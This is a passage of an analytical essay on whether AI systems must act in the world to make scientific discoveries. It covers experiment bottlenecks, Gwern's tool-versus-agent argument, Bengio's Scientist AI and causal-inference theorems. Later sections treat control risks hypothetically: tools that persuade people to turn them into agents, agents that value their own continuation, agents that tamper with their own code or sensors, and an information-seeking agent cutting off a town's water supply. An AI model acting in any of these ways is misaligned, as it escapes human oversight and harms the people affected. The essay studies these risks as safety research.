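|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Amodei nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. In a field where lab work takes up 90% of the cycle, faster thinking alone would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.11. The remaining factor of nine would have to come from needing fewer cycles, running many of them at once, or inventing quicker experiments. Amodei expects all three to help. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and that many of them don't depend on one another. But he is very sceptical that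 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take some minimum time and some have to wait for the results of others.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also questions how many experiments a learner needs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group argues that the cars learned slowly because their software used data inefficiently, and that nothing prevents future AI from using data better than people do.

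That reply works well for driving but only partly for medicine. The number of patients a trial needs depends on how much patients differ and how well the drug works, as well as on how cleverly researchers analyse the results. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They need about 1,600 patients in each group if the drug raises the recovery rate to 55%, but only about 40 if it raises the rate to 80%.

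Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to the fact that most new drugs barely work, and notes that mRNA vaccines for COVID were approved in nine months. An AI could therefore shorten trials by designing better drugs. But some effects take time to observe, however large they are. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that if AI doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years, people might not yet know that it had.

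Even a drug that AI helped to find has to go through trials in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The results of its Phase 2a trial, an early test in a small group of patients, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and designing the molecule faster would not have shortened that period.

### Where the bottleneck has moved

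Many scientists say that testing is already holding them back. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net time saving from AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But about 44% of all those surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as Hall (2026) also reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

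These figures are what one would expect if experiments were becoming the constraint, but they don't prove it. They record scientists' own impressions, and the online panels used to recruit them may have attracted heavy users of AI. Even if the bottleneck has moved downstream, it may not be in the laboratory. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A longer backlog of untested hypotheses would also mean little if most of them were poor. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that the team had not examined their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

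Checking AI's work also takes time. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, as Hall notes, but a biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. AI has solved open problems in mathematics but hasn't accelerated drug discovery nearly as much. The need for experiments probably explains part of that difference. Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can automatically grade the proofs an AI writes in training.

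In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of academics with a ChatGPT plan for researchers, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their own field. That is compatible with a shortage of laboratories, which limits how fast a machine can learn but not what it can eventually learn. If a question takes four years of trials, a machine that can get the trials run will have its answer in four years. Slow experiments therefore affect when a machine could answer questions that existing records leave open, but not how well it can read those records. The difference between a delay and a permanent limit matters less when each experiment depends on the one before, because twenty such experiments of ten years each would take two centuries, whoever planned them.

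## The view that acting makes a system a better learner

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an oracle that waits to read the results of other people's experiments would lose out to a system that acts for itself, because acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. Such a "tool AI" calculates the best option and displays it, and people decide whether to follow it.

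Gwern's economic argument is that people slow machines down, much as slow experiments do. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double its speed. Events have favoured this argument. In a 2023 online discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. But the commenter attributed this to agents making money, which doesn't show that they learn better.

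### Layers of action

The argument about learning starts from a broad idea of what an action is. An algorithm that can learn which move to make in a game can also learn which example to study next or how long to think about a problem. Gwern sorts these choices by where in the system they occur:

| Layer | What the system chooses | Does the choice reach outside the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| A single computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, what to look up | Only if it consults an outside source |
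| Training | Which examples to study next, how large a correction to make after an error | No |
| Data selection | Which new data to ask for | Only if someone has to collect them |
| Design | The network's structure and settings | No |
| Environment | Which experiments or moves to try | Yes, unless the environment is a simulation |

Most of the essay's examples come from the first four layers. Language models, for instance, owe much of their ability to attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts of a network's input. An oracle can also have attention and choose which of its records to reread. If choosing what to think about counts as acting, every capable oracle acts, and Gwern's conclusion is compatible with a machine that never intervenes in the world.

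The dispute is about the last layer. Gwern's main point about it is that records of skilled people leave out most of what can go wrong. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because no human in the records tried them. Records of unskilled behaviour leave out successes. A file of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that studied it could not learn to pick anything up. A system that controls the arm can repeat the movements that came closest to a grip and improve on them.

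These are good reasons to want data tailored to the learner's mistakes so far. They don't settle whether the learner has to produce the data itself. Researchers can test this by giving one learner's self-chosen data to another.

### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always choose to only answer, so the best agent matches the best tool even where acting doesn't help and does better wherever it does.

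This view is right about ideal systems. Gwern argues that for it to hold for real ones, the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time left for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

A small example shows how much a system can lose by exploring. Suppose it has a method that solves half the problems it meets, and it could try a new method that is equally likely to solve 60% or 20% of them. Twenty trials would nearly always show which. The new method would solve 40% of the trial problems on average, instead of 50%, so the system would expect to lose two solutions during the trials. If the new method is the better one, it will then solve one extra problem in every ten. Since the chance of that is one half, the expected gain is one extra solution in every twenty problems. Exploring therefore produces a net gain, on average, only if more than 40 problems remain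 after the trials. A shorter test would lose fewer solutions but would lead the system to pick the wrong method more often. A real agent also needs trials to learn when exploring is worthwhile.

Some trials also can't be undone. A chemist's freedom to decline the next reaction doesn't reverse the damage if the last one exploded.

Real systems also have limited data and computing power. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and that extra flexibility uses up data and can take far more computing power to train. Gwern expects agents to outperform simpler systems in the long run, but a simpler system may do better with a fixed amount of data.

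Even for ideal systems, the proof shows that extra options are valuable but has little bearing on goals. The same reasoning shows that an oracle with a search engine is at least as good as one without. Extra options also improve understanding only if the system uses them for that purpose. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an oracle might change the world to make its questions easier. For example, a traffic forecaster that could close roads could predict empty streets perfectly, raising its score without improving its understanding of traffic.

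### Human records and experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) set out the current form of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that AI has nearly used up the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that imitating people probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Human data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, they write, because these are beyond what people currently understand. In their view, systems will have to learn mainly from experience, meaning data from their own interaction with an environment.

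Silver and Sutton also want to change how developers score these systems. If an expert rates a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can't discover a good cake that the expert wrongly expects to dislike. It can discover one if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. They call this second kind of score a grounded reward because it measures what actually happened. They warn that without grounding, a system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A machine trained on expert answers 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and in their account people moved past each such way of reasoning by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles.

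This is convincing as a criticism of imitation. A system trained only to say what experts would say isn't rewarded for correcting them. But an oracle can also treat records as evidence about the world, as Kepler treated Tycho's observations, and then it isn't limited by the experts' opinions. Grounding also doesn't always require the learner to act. A system that must predict the next measurement in a telescope archive is scored against an observation of the sky, even if astronomers made it years ago.

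The successes that supporters cite, AlphaGo and AlphaProof, also come from unusual environments, where the rules were known exactly and ran on a computer. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to about professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Everything AlphaGo discovered was already implied by the rules of Go, so self-play gave it the result of a very long calculation.

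This shows that a learner can go far beyond human examples, and the cap that Silver and Sutton describe is real for a system that only copies them. But it doesn't show that the learner needed new information about the world. No one understands the liver well enough for a machine to simulate the effects of ten years on a new drug, so that experience has to be physical. Silver and Sutton accept that the speed of physical experience may then limit how fast AI progresses.

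### How much comes from prediction

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, takes nearly the opposite view of where intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares intelligence to physical strength. A strongwoman can carry more than he can, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. The forklift has no aims of its own, and different drivers can use it. Barak thinks models like GPT supply intelligence in the same way. They learn by predicting how a text continues, and he thinks a good enough predictor could do almost anything that can be put as a question. He imagines a model that reads a year of physics papers and has to predict the next one.

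Barak accepts that people will build useful agents. In the discussion under the post, he describes a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 and says the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing resources, with only a thin layer of further training and instructions on top to turn it into an agent. He reasons that training a large model takes an enormous number of small corrections, and a system can't make that many if it has to act and wait for a reward before each one.

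Models released since then have weakened this reply in two ways. The first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, showed that a small share of the computation can have a large effect. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the computation used to train them, but it taught them to make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. The extra length improved their results more than the training did directly. Using longer chains of thought is an example of what Gwern describes as choosing how long to compute. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Tillman thinks this has probably sped up AI progress in general.

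The share of training computation used for reinforcement learning has also grown. The software company Cursor disclosed that it used more computation on reinforcement learning and related training for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had been used to train the base model on prediction, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). More reinforcement learning can still help a model that has already had a lot. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model made from Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Another round raised the score from 44.2% to 50.0% on one coding benchmark and from 68.5% to 73.0% on another. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously could not do however long they thought, though it cautions that there is little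 data on how these gains grow.

So 99.9% is no longer a safe estimate, and trial and error now contributes much more than a small final adjustment. Still, all of these models began as predictors of text, and the robot arm example suggests why. Trial and error needs an occasional success to build on, and a network that writes random symbols will never solve an equation by luck. Learning to predict text gets the model to the point where some of its attempts work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with the major recent gains, but notes that developers are still improving the prediction stage too.

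Much of this reinforcement learning takes place in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. A developer could train a model this way and then use it only to answer questions, in which case it would still be an oracle even though it had benefited from trial and error.

### What a capable agent must know

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind connect acting well with understanding. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds for almost all environments of the kind they study, however the agent was built.

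The two coins from the first section show how the proof works. Suppose someone announces that they will force X to 1 with probability p and otherwise force Y to 0. The agent can buy a ticket that pays out if Y comes up 1, and the ticket is worth its price only if that chance is above 0.4. In model A, where X causes Y, the chance is 0.8 × p, so a good agent starts buying when p passes 0.5. In model B, where Y causes X, the chance is 0.5 × p, so it starts when p passes 0.8. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can work out what forcing X does to Y, without looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole causal graph behind the agent's payoff. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links.

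They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To make good decisions there from the first day, without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can complete sequences of up to n subgoals, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action in some situation leads to a given result. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

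|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent must choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. An observer then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 30. The number at which the agent switches goals, divided by 100, is close to the probability that the button opens the door.

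An agent needs a more accurate model to pursue longer goals. If P is one half and the agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one, the formula limits the error in the estimate to about 7.5 percentage points when n is 101, and 2.4 points when n is 1,001. The same team proved that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need a model. An agent with long goals doesn't need to know everything about causes, either. If two variables change at the same moment, it can pursue its goals without knowing which one drives the other, but an agent that has to cope with interventions on those variables does need to know.

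These results show that an agent that performs this well must have a model. They don't show that a system with a model must be an agent, or that it must have acquired the model by acting. In the 2024 theorem, the "agent" makes decisions that don't affect its environment, such as classifying images or making forecasts. The theorem therefore applies as much to an oracle that gives good answers about interventions as to a robot.

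The 2025 experiments even include agents that learned passively. Richens and colleagues built a small artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions, and trained agents on records of random actions that the agents had no part in choosing. Agents trained on longer records achieved longer goals, and the model of the world that the researchers recovered from the agents' choices became more accurate.

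Knowledge can also lead to competence. Richens and Everitt prove that someone with an accurate causal model of an environment can work out the best decisions for any goal in it, wherever the model came from. Richens and colleagues still see a need for learning on the job in places too complicated to model in advance, and they note that the environment's speed will limit this learning. But acting for rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn about causes, because it can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. An agent could keep earning rewards forever by betting on the two undisturbed coins and never learn which one drives the other.

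## The view that others can run the experiments

People who accept that discovery needs experiments can still deny that an AI system has to run them itself. Some theoretical physicists never run experiments; they work out what would tell two theories apart, and colleagues build the apparatus and report the results. Similarly, an AI system could propose an experiment, people could decide whether to carry it out, and the results would be added to the data it is given.

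### From tool AI to Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky suggested this arrangement in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which argued for tool AI. In his description, a tool and an agent both use an existing data set to calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but only the agent carries out that action.

Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data to compare its options, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed. It might have a few safe actions, such as querying Google, but otherwise it would suggest what data to collect and explain why. Once particular steps of human review had proved reliable, people could let the system skip them, one field at a time.

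*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a research plan. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, later founded LawZero to pursue it. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates causal theories and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions using those weights.

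This system would propose experiments and leave people to perform or simulate them. It would look for experiments likely to distinguish between the competing theories, and the results would feed into the next round of proposals. Because there are too many possible experiments to list, Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network that generates candidates, producing the more informative ones more often. Another copy of the Scientist AI would act as a guardrail, blocking any proposal it estimated was too likely to cause harm.

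LawZero's 2026 overview, *The Scientist AI*, gives experiments a smaller role. In it, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, which are the actions open to a system; goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes in the world to others; and intelligence. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display weights. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Fornasiere and colleagues want a system that is highly intelligent but has as few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

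To keep goals from developing during training, they propose "consequence invariance". The part of the system that estimates probabilities would be trained only on how accurately it answered the question given the data it had, never on what its answers led to in the world.

The overview also states that the system performs no experiments and has no goal of understanding more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit every past observation equally well, it averages over them. Fornasiere and colleagues write that it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and that users have no way to give it one.

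One of the system's main uses in the 2025 plan was to find the experiment that would distinguish between two such theories. The two positions are compatible if a person asks which experiment would do this, since a system can answer without any drive to see the experiment run. But the overview describes no experiment generator and seems to leave it to people to notice that an experiment is needed.

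### Averaging over two models

In the two-coin example, if someone forces X to 1, the chance that Y comes up 1 is 0.8 in model A, where X causes Y, and 0.5 in model B, where Y causes X. A system that assigns equal probability to the two models averages these chances and answers 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

That answer fairly reflects its uncertainty. Across many such pairs, half of each kind, Y would be 1 about 65% of the time. But the answer is wrong for any particular pair, because the true chance is either 80% or 50%.

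For some purposes, averaging the predictions of competing theories is enough. Bengio and colleagues value the average as protection against overconfidence, since a system that settled on one of two equally good explanations might classify a dangerous action as safe. Suppose one theory implies that a treatment kills 10% of patients and an equally likely theory implies that it kills none. The average is 5%, which is too high to give the treatment to healthy people. A monitor could block the treatment on that basis without anyone running an experiment. Bengio gives monitoring as an example use in the conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*.

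If the second theory is true, though, the monitor will keep blocking a harmless treatment until someone tests it, which is a drawback of the 2026 position. But the system could still learn from tests that other people chose to run, so this drawback doesn't prove some critics' claim that causal inference rules out a Scientist AI altogether.

### Ranking experiments without running them

An oracle can help people choose those tests by calculating each one's *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that an experiment promises before anyone runs it. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

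−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit at even odds and falls to zero when one theory is certain. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating idealised learning agents, defines information gain as the entropy before a result minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the oracle averages over the possible results. For a single trial of do(X=1), starting from even odds between the two models, the calculation is:

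| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of model A afterwards | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1 | 0.65 | 0.615 | 0.961 bits |
| Y=0 | 0.35 | 0.286 | 0.863 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.961 + 0.35 × 0.863, or about 0.927 bits. The trial is therefore expected to yield about 0.073 bits of information. Observing the undisturbed coins once more would yield no information, because each possible result has the same probability under both models.

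The figure of 0.073 bits is also the average extra log loss from predicting 0.65 for the trial instead of using the true model's probability.

The ranking changes as results arrive. Suppose repeated trials have practically ruled out model A and left two equally likely candidates, model B and the model in which both coins copy a hidden third coin. Forcing X can't distinguish between these two, so it is now expected to yield no information, while forcing Y is expected to yield 0.073 bits.

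None of this requires the oracle to act, because it calculates every number from the theories it already has. In the training method that Bengio and colleagues propose, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to the theories' weights, and simulates a result as if that theory were true. It then compares the probability that theory gave the result with the average probability over all the theories.

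With the coins, it might pick do(X=1), draw model A and invent the result Y=1. This result has a probability of 0.8 under model A, and the average across the models is 0.65, so the draw scores log₂(0.8/0.65), or about 0.30 bits. Some other draws score below zero, and over many draws the mean approaches 0.073. A second network can learn from these invented results, without any real coin flips, to quickly estimate the gain from a new experiment.

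However, the calculation covers only the theories the system has thought of. An oracle might consider only models A and B when both coins actually copy a hidden third one. After enough trials with X forced, it would be nearly certain of model B, and its ranking would show almost nothing left to gain from any experiment. Someone in a laboratory might force Y anyway, perhaps by accident, and discover the mistake. An oracle could reserve some probability for theories it hasn't thought of, but it couldn't calculate what they predict. A person who occasionally runs a low-ranked experiment would therefore be a useful safeguard.

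### The delay that people add

Human review slows research proportionally more when the experiments are short. A month of review makes a four-year drug trial only about 2% longer. But if a robot could run a chemical test in one minute and a person needed ten minutes to approve it, each test would take eleven times as long.

People can reduce the delay by approving experiments in groups. Twenty-four trials that all force X to 1 need only one approval. A series in which each step depends on the last result is harder to approve in advance, although Karnofsky's list of safe actions could cover some of it. The delay matters most where experiments are fast and cheap, as they are in software, and Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools is strongest there.

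Bengio doesn't expect companies to accept the delay voluntarily. When asked after a talk in April 2025 how to convince the leading laboratories not to develop agents, he answered, "We're not going to be able to do that", and said that only regulation and governance could restrain them (Bengio 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). If he is right, developers are unlikely to choose the slower arrangement, but that doesn't affect what an oracle could learn from the same results.

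### Whether good proposals require a goal

A more serious worry is that training a system to propose informative experiments might teach it to care about what happens in the world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as fully as possible. This agent is halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the same kind of prediction to choose actions that maximise a reward. Orseau's agent needs no outside reward because it values learning itself.

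*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions of the knowledge-seeking agent. One seeks entropy, so it prefers observations it can't predict. If the world has real randomness, this agent could watch a fair coin being flipped forever. The other seeks expected information gain, the quantity calculated above for the two coins. Orseau et al. showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the second agent doesn't mistake noise for information. They also proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. A Solomonoff predictor trained on records has no such guarantee for actions missing from those records.

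Seeking knowledge also protects an agent from one kind of self-deception. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent decide what its own sensors report. An agent that seeks reward would use the box to set its reward to the maximum, and one that seeks correct predictions would feed itself a predictable sequence and so stop observing the world. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because the box would stop it from learning about the world.

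Ring and Orseau describe this agent as interested in every part of its environment. That interest is useful in a scientist, but it could harm people who live in the environment. If X were a town's water supply, an agent that cared only about information would cut it off to gain 0.073 bits. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's code, and found that the threat of death made the agent more timid. An agent that values future learning has a reason to keep itself running.

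Exploration can also endanger the explorer. The post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a result its author proved with Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. An agent that explores enough to guarantee strong long-run performance in any environment will explore enough to destroy itself in an environment with even modest dangers. The author advises having a person or some other trusted entity explore instead. Orseau's information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, but like any Bayesian learner, it has to judge where the traps are from its starting beliefs.

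Whether a Scientist AI would acquire such a goal depends on how developers score its proposals. If they ran the approved experiments and rewarded the system for how much it learned from the real results, it would earn nothing from rejected proposals, so training could reward it for persuading the reviewers. The 2025 plan bases the score on invented results, so persuading people would not raise it.

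Bengio and colleagues still see a danger that the system will propose tampering with its information sources, for instance by altering its own code. They would exclude such plans from the experiments it may consider, and have it treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. This seems sensible, but a powerful search is good at finding gaps in a definition, so the approach relies on developers to define tampering without leaving any.

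The stricter 2026 rule forbids training the estimator to improve its anticipated future performance. Fornasiere and colleagues apply this rule only to the estimator. Applied to the whole system, it would seem to forbid training an experiment generator, because expected information gain is a forecast of how much an experiment will improve the system's knowledge. They allow a separate generator to produce even misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral estimator will judge them. The two designs could therefore be combined if the generator proposed experiments and the estimator supplied the probabilities of their results and risks. The overview doesn't spell out this arrangement, and people would still have to decide how much risk an experiment was worth.

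### People as the system's hands

A system that can't act might still achieve goals through the people who follow its advice. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best plan for almost any goal would use the AI itself. A tool asked for such a plan might therefore recommend that people turn it into an agent. It might also get people to consult it often and always follow its suggestions, which would indirectly make it an agent.

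One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. The post's author replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The reply is right, but it applies to systems that search for the best way to achieve something in the world, whereas an oracle that compares do(X=1) with one more observation only calculates two numbers.

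Even a purely predictive system can influence events, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a bank's customers read the system's forecasts of whether the bank will fail. If the system forecasts a 10% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is in fact 10%. A forecast of 90% would make them rush to withdraw their money, raising the chance to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives.

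The designers' main reply is to ask a different question, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast, which has one right answer. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing that answer would do harm. Bengio and colleagues would also start the system afresh for every question, making it hard for the system to pursue a plan across many answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask how likely failure would be if the system gave a particular forecast, and repeat the question for other forecasts. They say ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

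Proposals for experiments are harder to isolate in this way because people are meant to act on them. Predictions of the results are easier to isolate, because a question about do(X=1) is about what happens when X is set to 1 from outside, and the answer doesn't depend on who suggested setting it. The choice of which experiments to propose still influences the world, and the safeguards there are the guardrail and people's freedom to refuse.

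That freedom may be limited in practice. A reviewer who had to approve 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. Another commenter on *Tools want to become agents* asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Karnofsky's plan to drop review steps as they prove reliable raises the same concern, although it at least requires evidence before each step.

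Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back what happened. Their own research cycle has much the same structure, since the system proposes an experiment and people run it and feed back the result. The two differ in the kind of question people ask, the guardrail, and whether anyone seriously considers refusing to carry out what the system suggests.

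Bengio accepted much of this point in the April 2025 talk, in response to the objection that scientists run experiments and that this is agentic. Bengio said that designing an experiment breaks down into a few well-defined calculations, none of which is agentic. Combining them and adding a guardrail gives "something that is agentic", with what Bengio considered fairly strong guarantees of safety. So even on the designer's account, the complete system that makes discoveries is an agent, although the part that understands doesn't need to be one.

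## What observation can and cannot reveal about causes

Some critics of Bengio's Scientist AI argue that it would fail as a scientist because no system can understand the world without acting in it. They point out that a correlation may reflect causation in either direction, a common cause, or how the recorded cases were chosen. A system that takes no actions can't tell which, they argue, unless it makes assumptions about causes. They add that Bengio's plan relies on conditional probabilities, which describe only associations, and that more data won't change this. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, makes a similar argument about AI in science generally, writing that knowledge of what happens when someone disturbs a system "cannot be passively observed in static data".

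The objection is too broad if it is applied to all data, because published reports of experiments are static data too. A conditional probability can describe an intervention if the records show who set which variables. For example, the chance that a patient recovered, given that a trial randomly assigned them the drug, is an ordinary conditional probability that describes the intervention do(X=1). The objection is much stronger for observational data, and mathematicians have worked out how much of it is true there.

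### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how likely a patient is to survive, given that the patient took a certain drug. A question about doing is how likely the patient would be to survive if someone gave them the drug. Questions about imagining, or counterfactual questions, are about how a past case would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a patient who took the drug and survived would have survived without it.

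*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug for which the levels of the hierarchy give very different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug saves all of them and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't detect resistance, but they can detect high blood pressure, which affects 95% of resistant patients and nobody else. They give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it.

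| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many survive among patients who took the drug, and among those who didn't? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would the drug have saved? | About 2% |

The drug appears to save lives in the records because doctors gave it mostly to the patients it helps. If a health official relied on those records and gave it to everyone, survival would fall from 44% to 25%.

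### What no amount of observation settles

Bareinboim's team proved the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, an observer who has unlimited data and knows every probability at one level exactly still cannot answer some questions at the next level.

The theorem has no exceptions when it comes to inferring the effects of interventions from observations. Whatever the true model is, some other model produces exactly the same observations but gives different answers about interventions. If the variables are correlated, one hidden cause that sets them all can produce the same records, as the hidden third coin did for X and Y. In that case, forcing one variable doesn't affect the others. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, describe this as essentially the familiar point that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

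A lack of correlation is just as ambiguous. In another example from *On Pearl's Hierarchy*, two hidden coins decide each patient's case. Patients get the treatment only if their coins match. They recover if the first coin shows 1, whether or not they are treated. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin shows 0 and second shows 1, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In the records, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

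The same problem affects neural networks. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true model there is a network that reproduces the observational data perfectly but behaves differently from the true model under intervention. Building the true causal graph into the network can sometimes fix this, but that requires already knowing the graph.

With three or more variables, observation can reveal the direction of some arrows. Suppose A and C are each correlated with B. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are correlated too, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The same happens if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both. But if A and C each cause B, they can be unrelated overall and correlated among cases with the same value of B. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated across all cars, but among cars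 that won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. An observer can therefore distinguish this last graph from the other three, but can't tell those three apart. Statisticians call such indistinguishable graphs Markov equivalent. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) explains that even infinite data can't separate them if all the records come from the same unchanging conditions and nothing more is known about the equations.

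Even this partial success depends on faithfulness, the assumption that variables look independent only when the causal graph implies it. A good thermostat violates this assumption by adjusting the boiler's output to offset heat loss. The boiler heats the house, but the temperature hardly changes, so it shows almost no correlation with the boiler's output. Ibeling and Icard note that for any given graph, such exact cancellations have probability zero if someone picks its parameters at random from a smooth distribution. But engineers don't pick thermostat settings at random, and evolution has given animals many similar regulators that keep them alive, including those for blood sugar and temperature. An observer who relied on faithfulness might miss these mechanisms.

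### What "almost all" means

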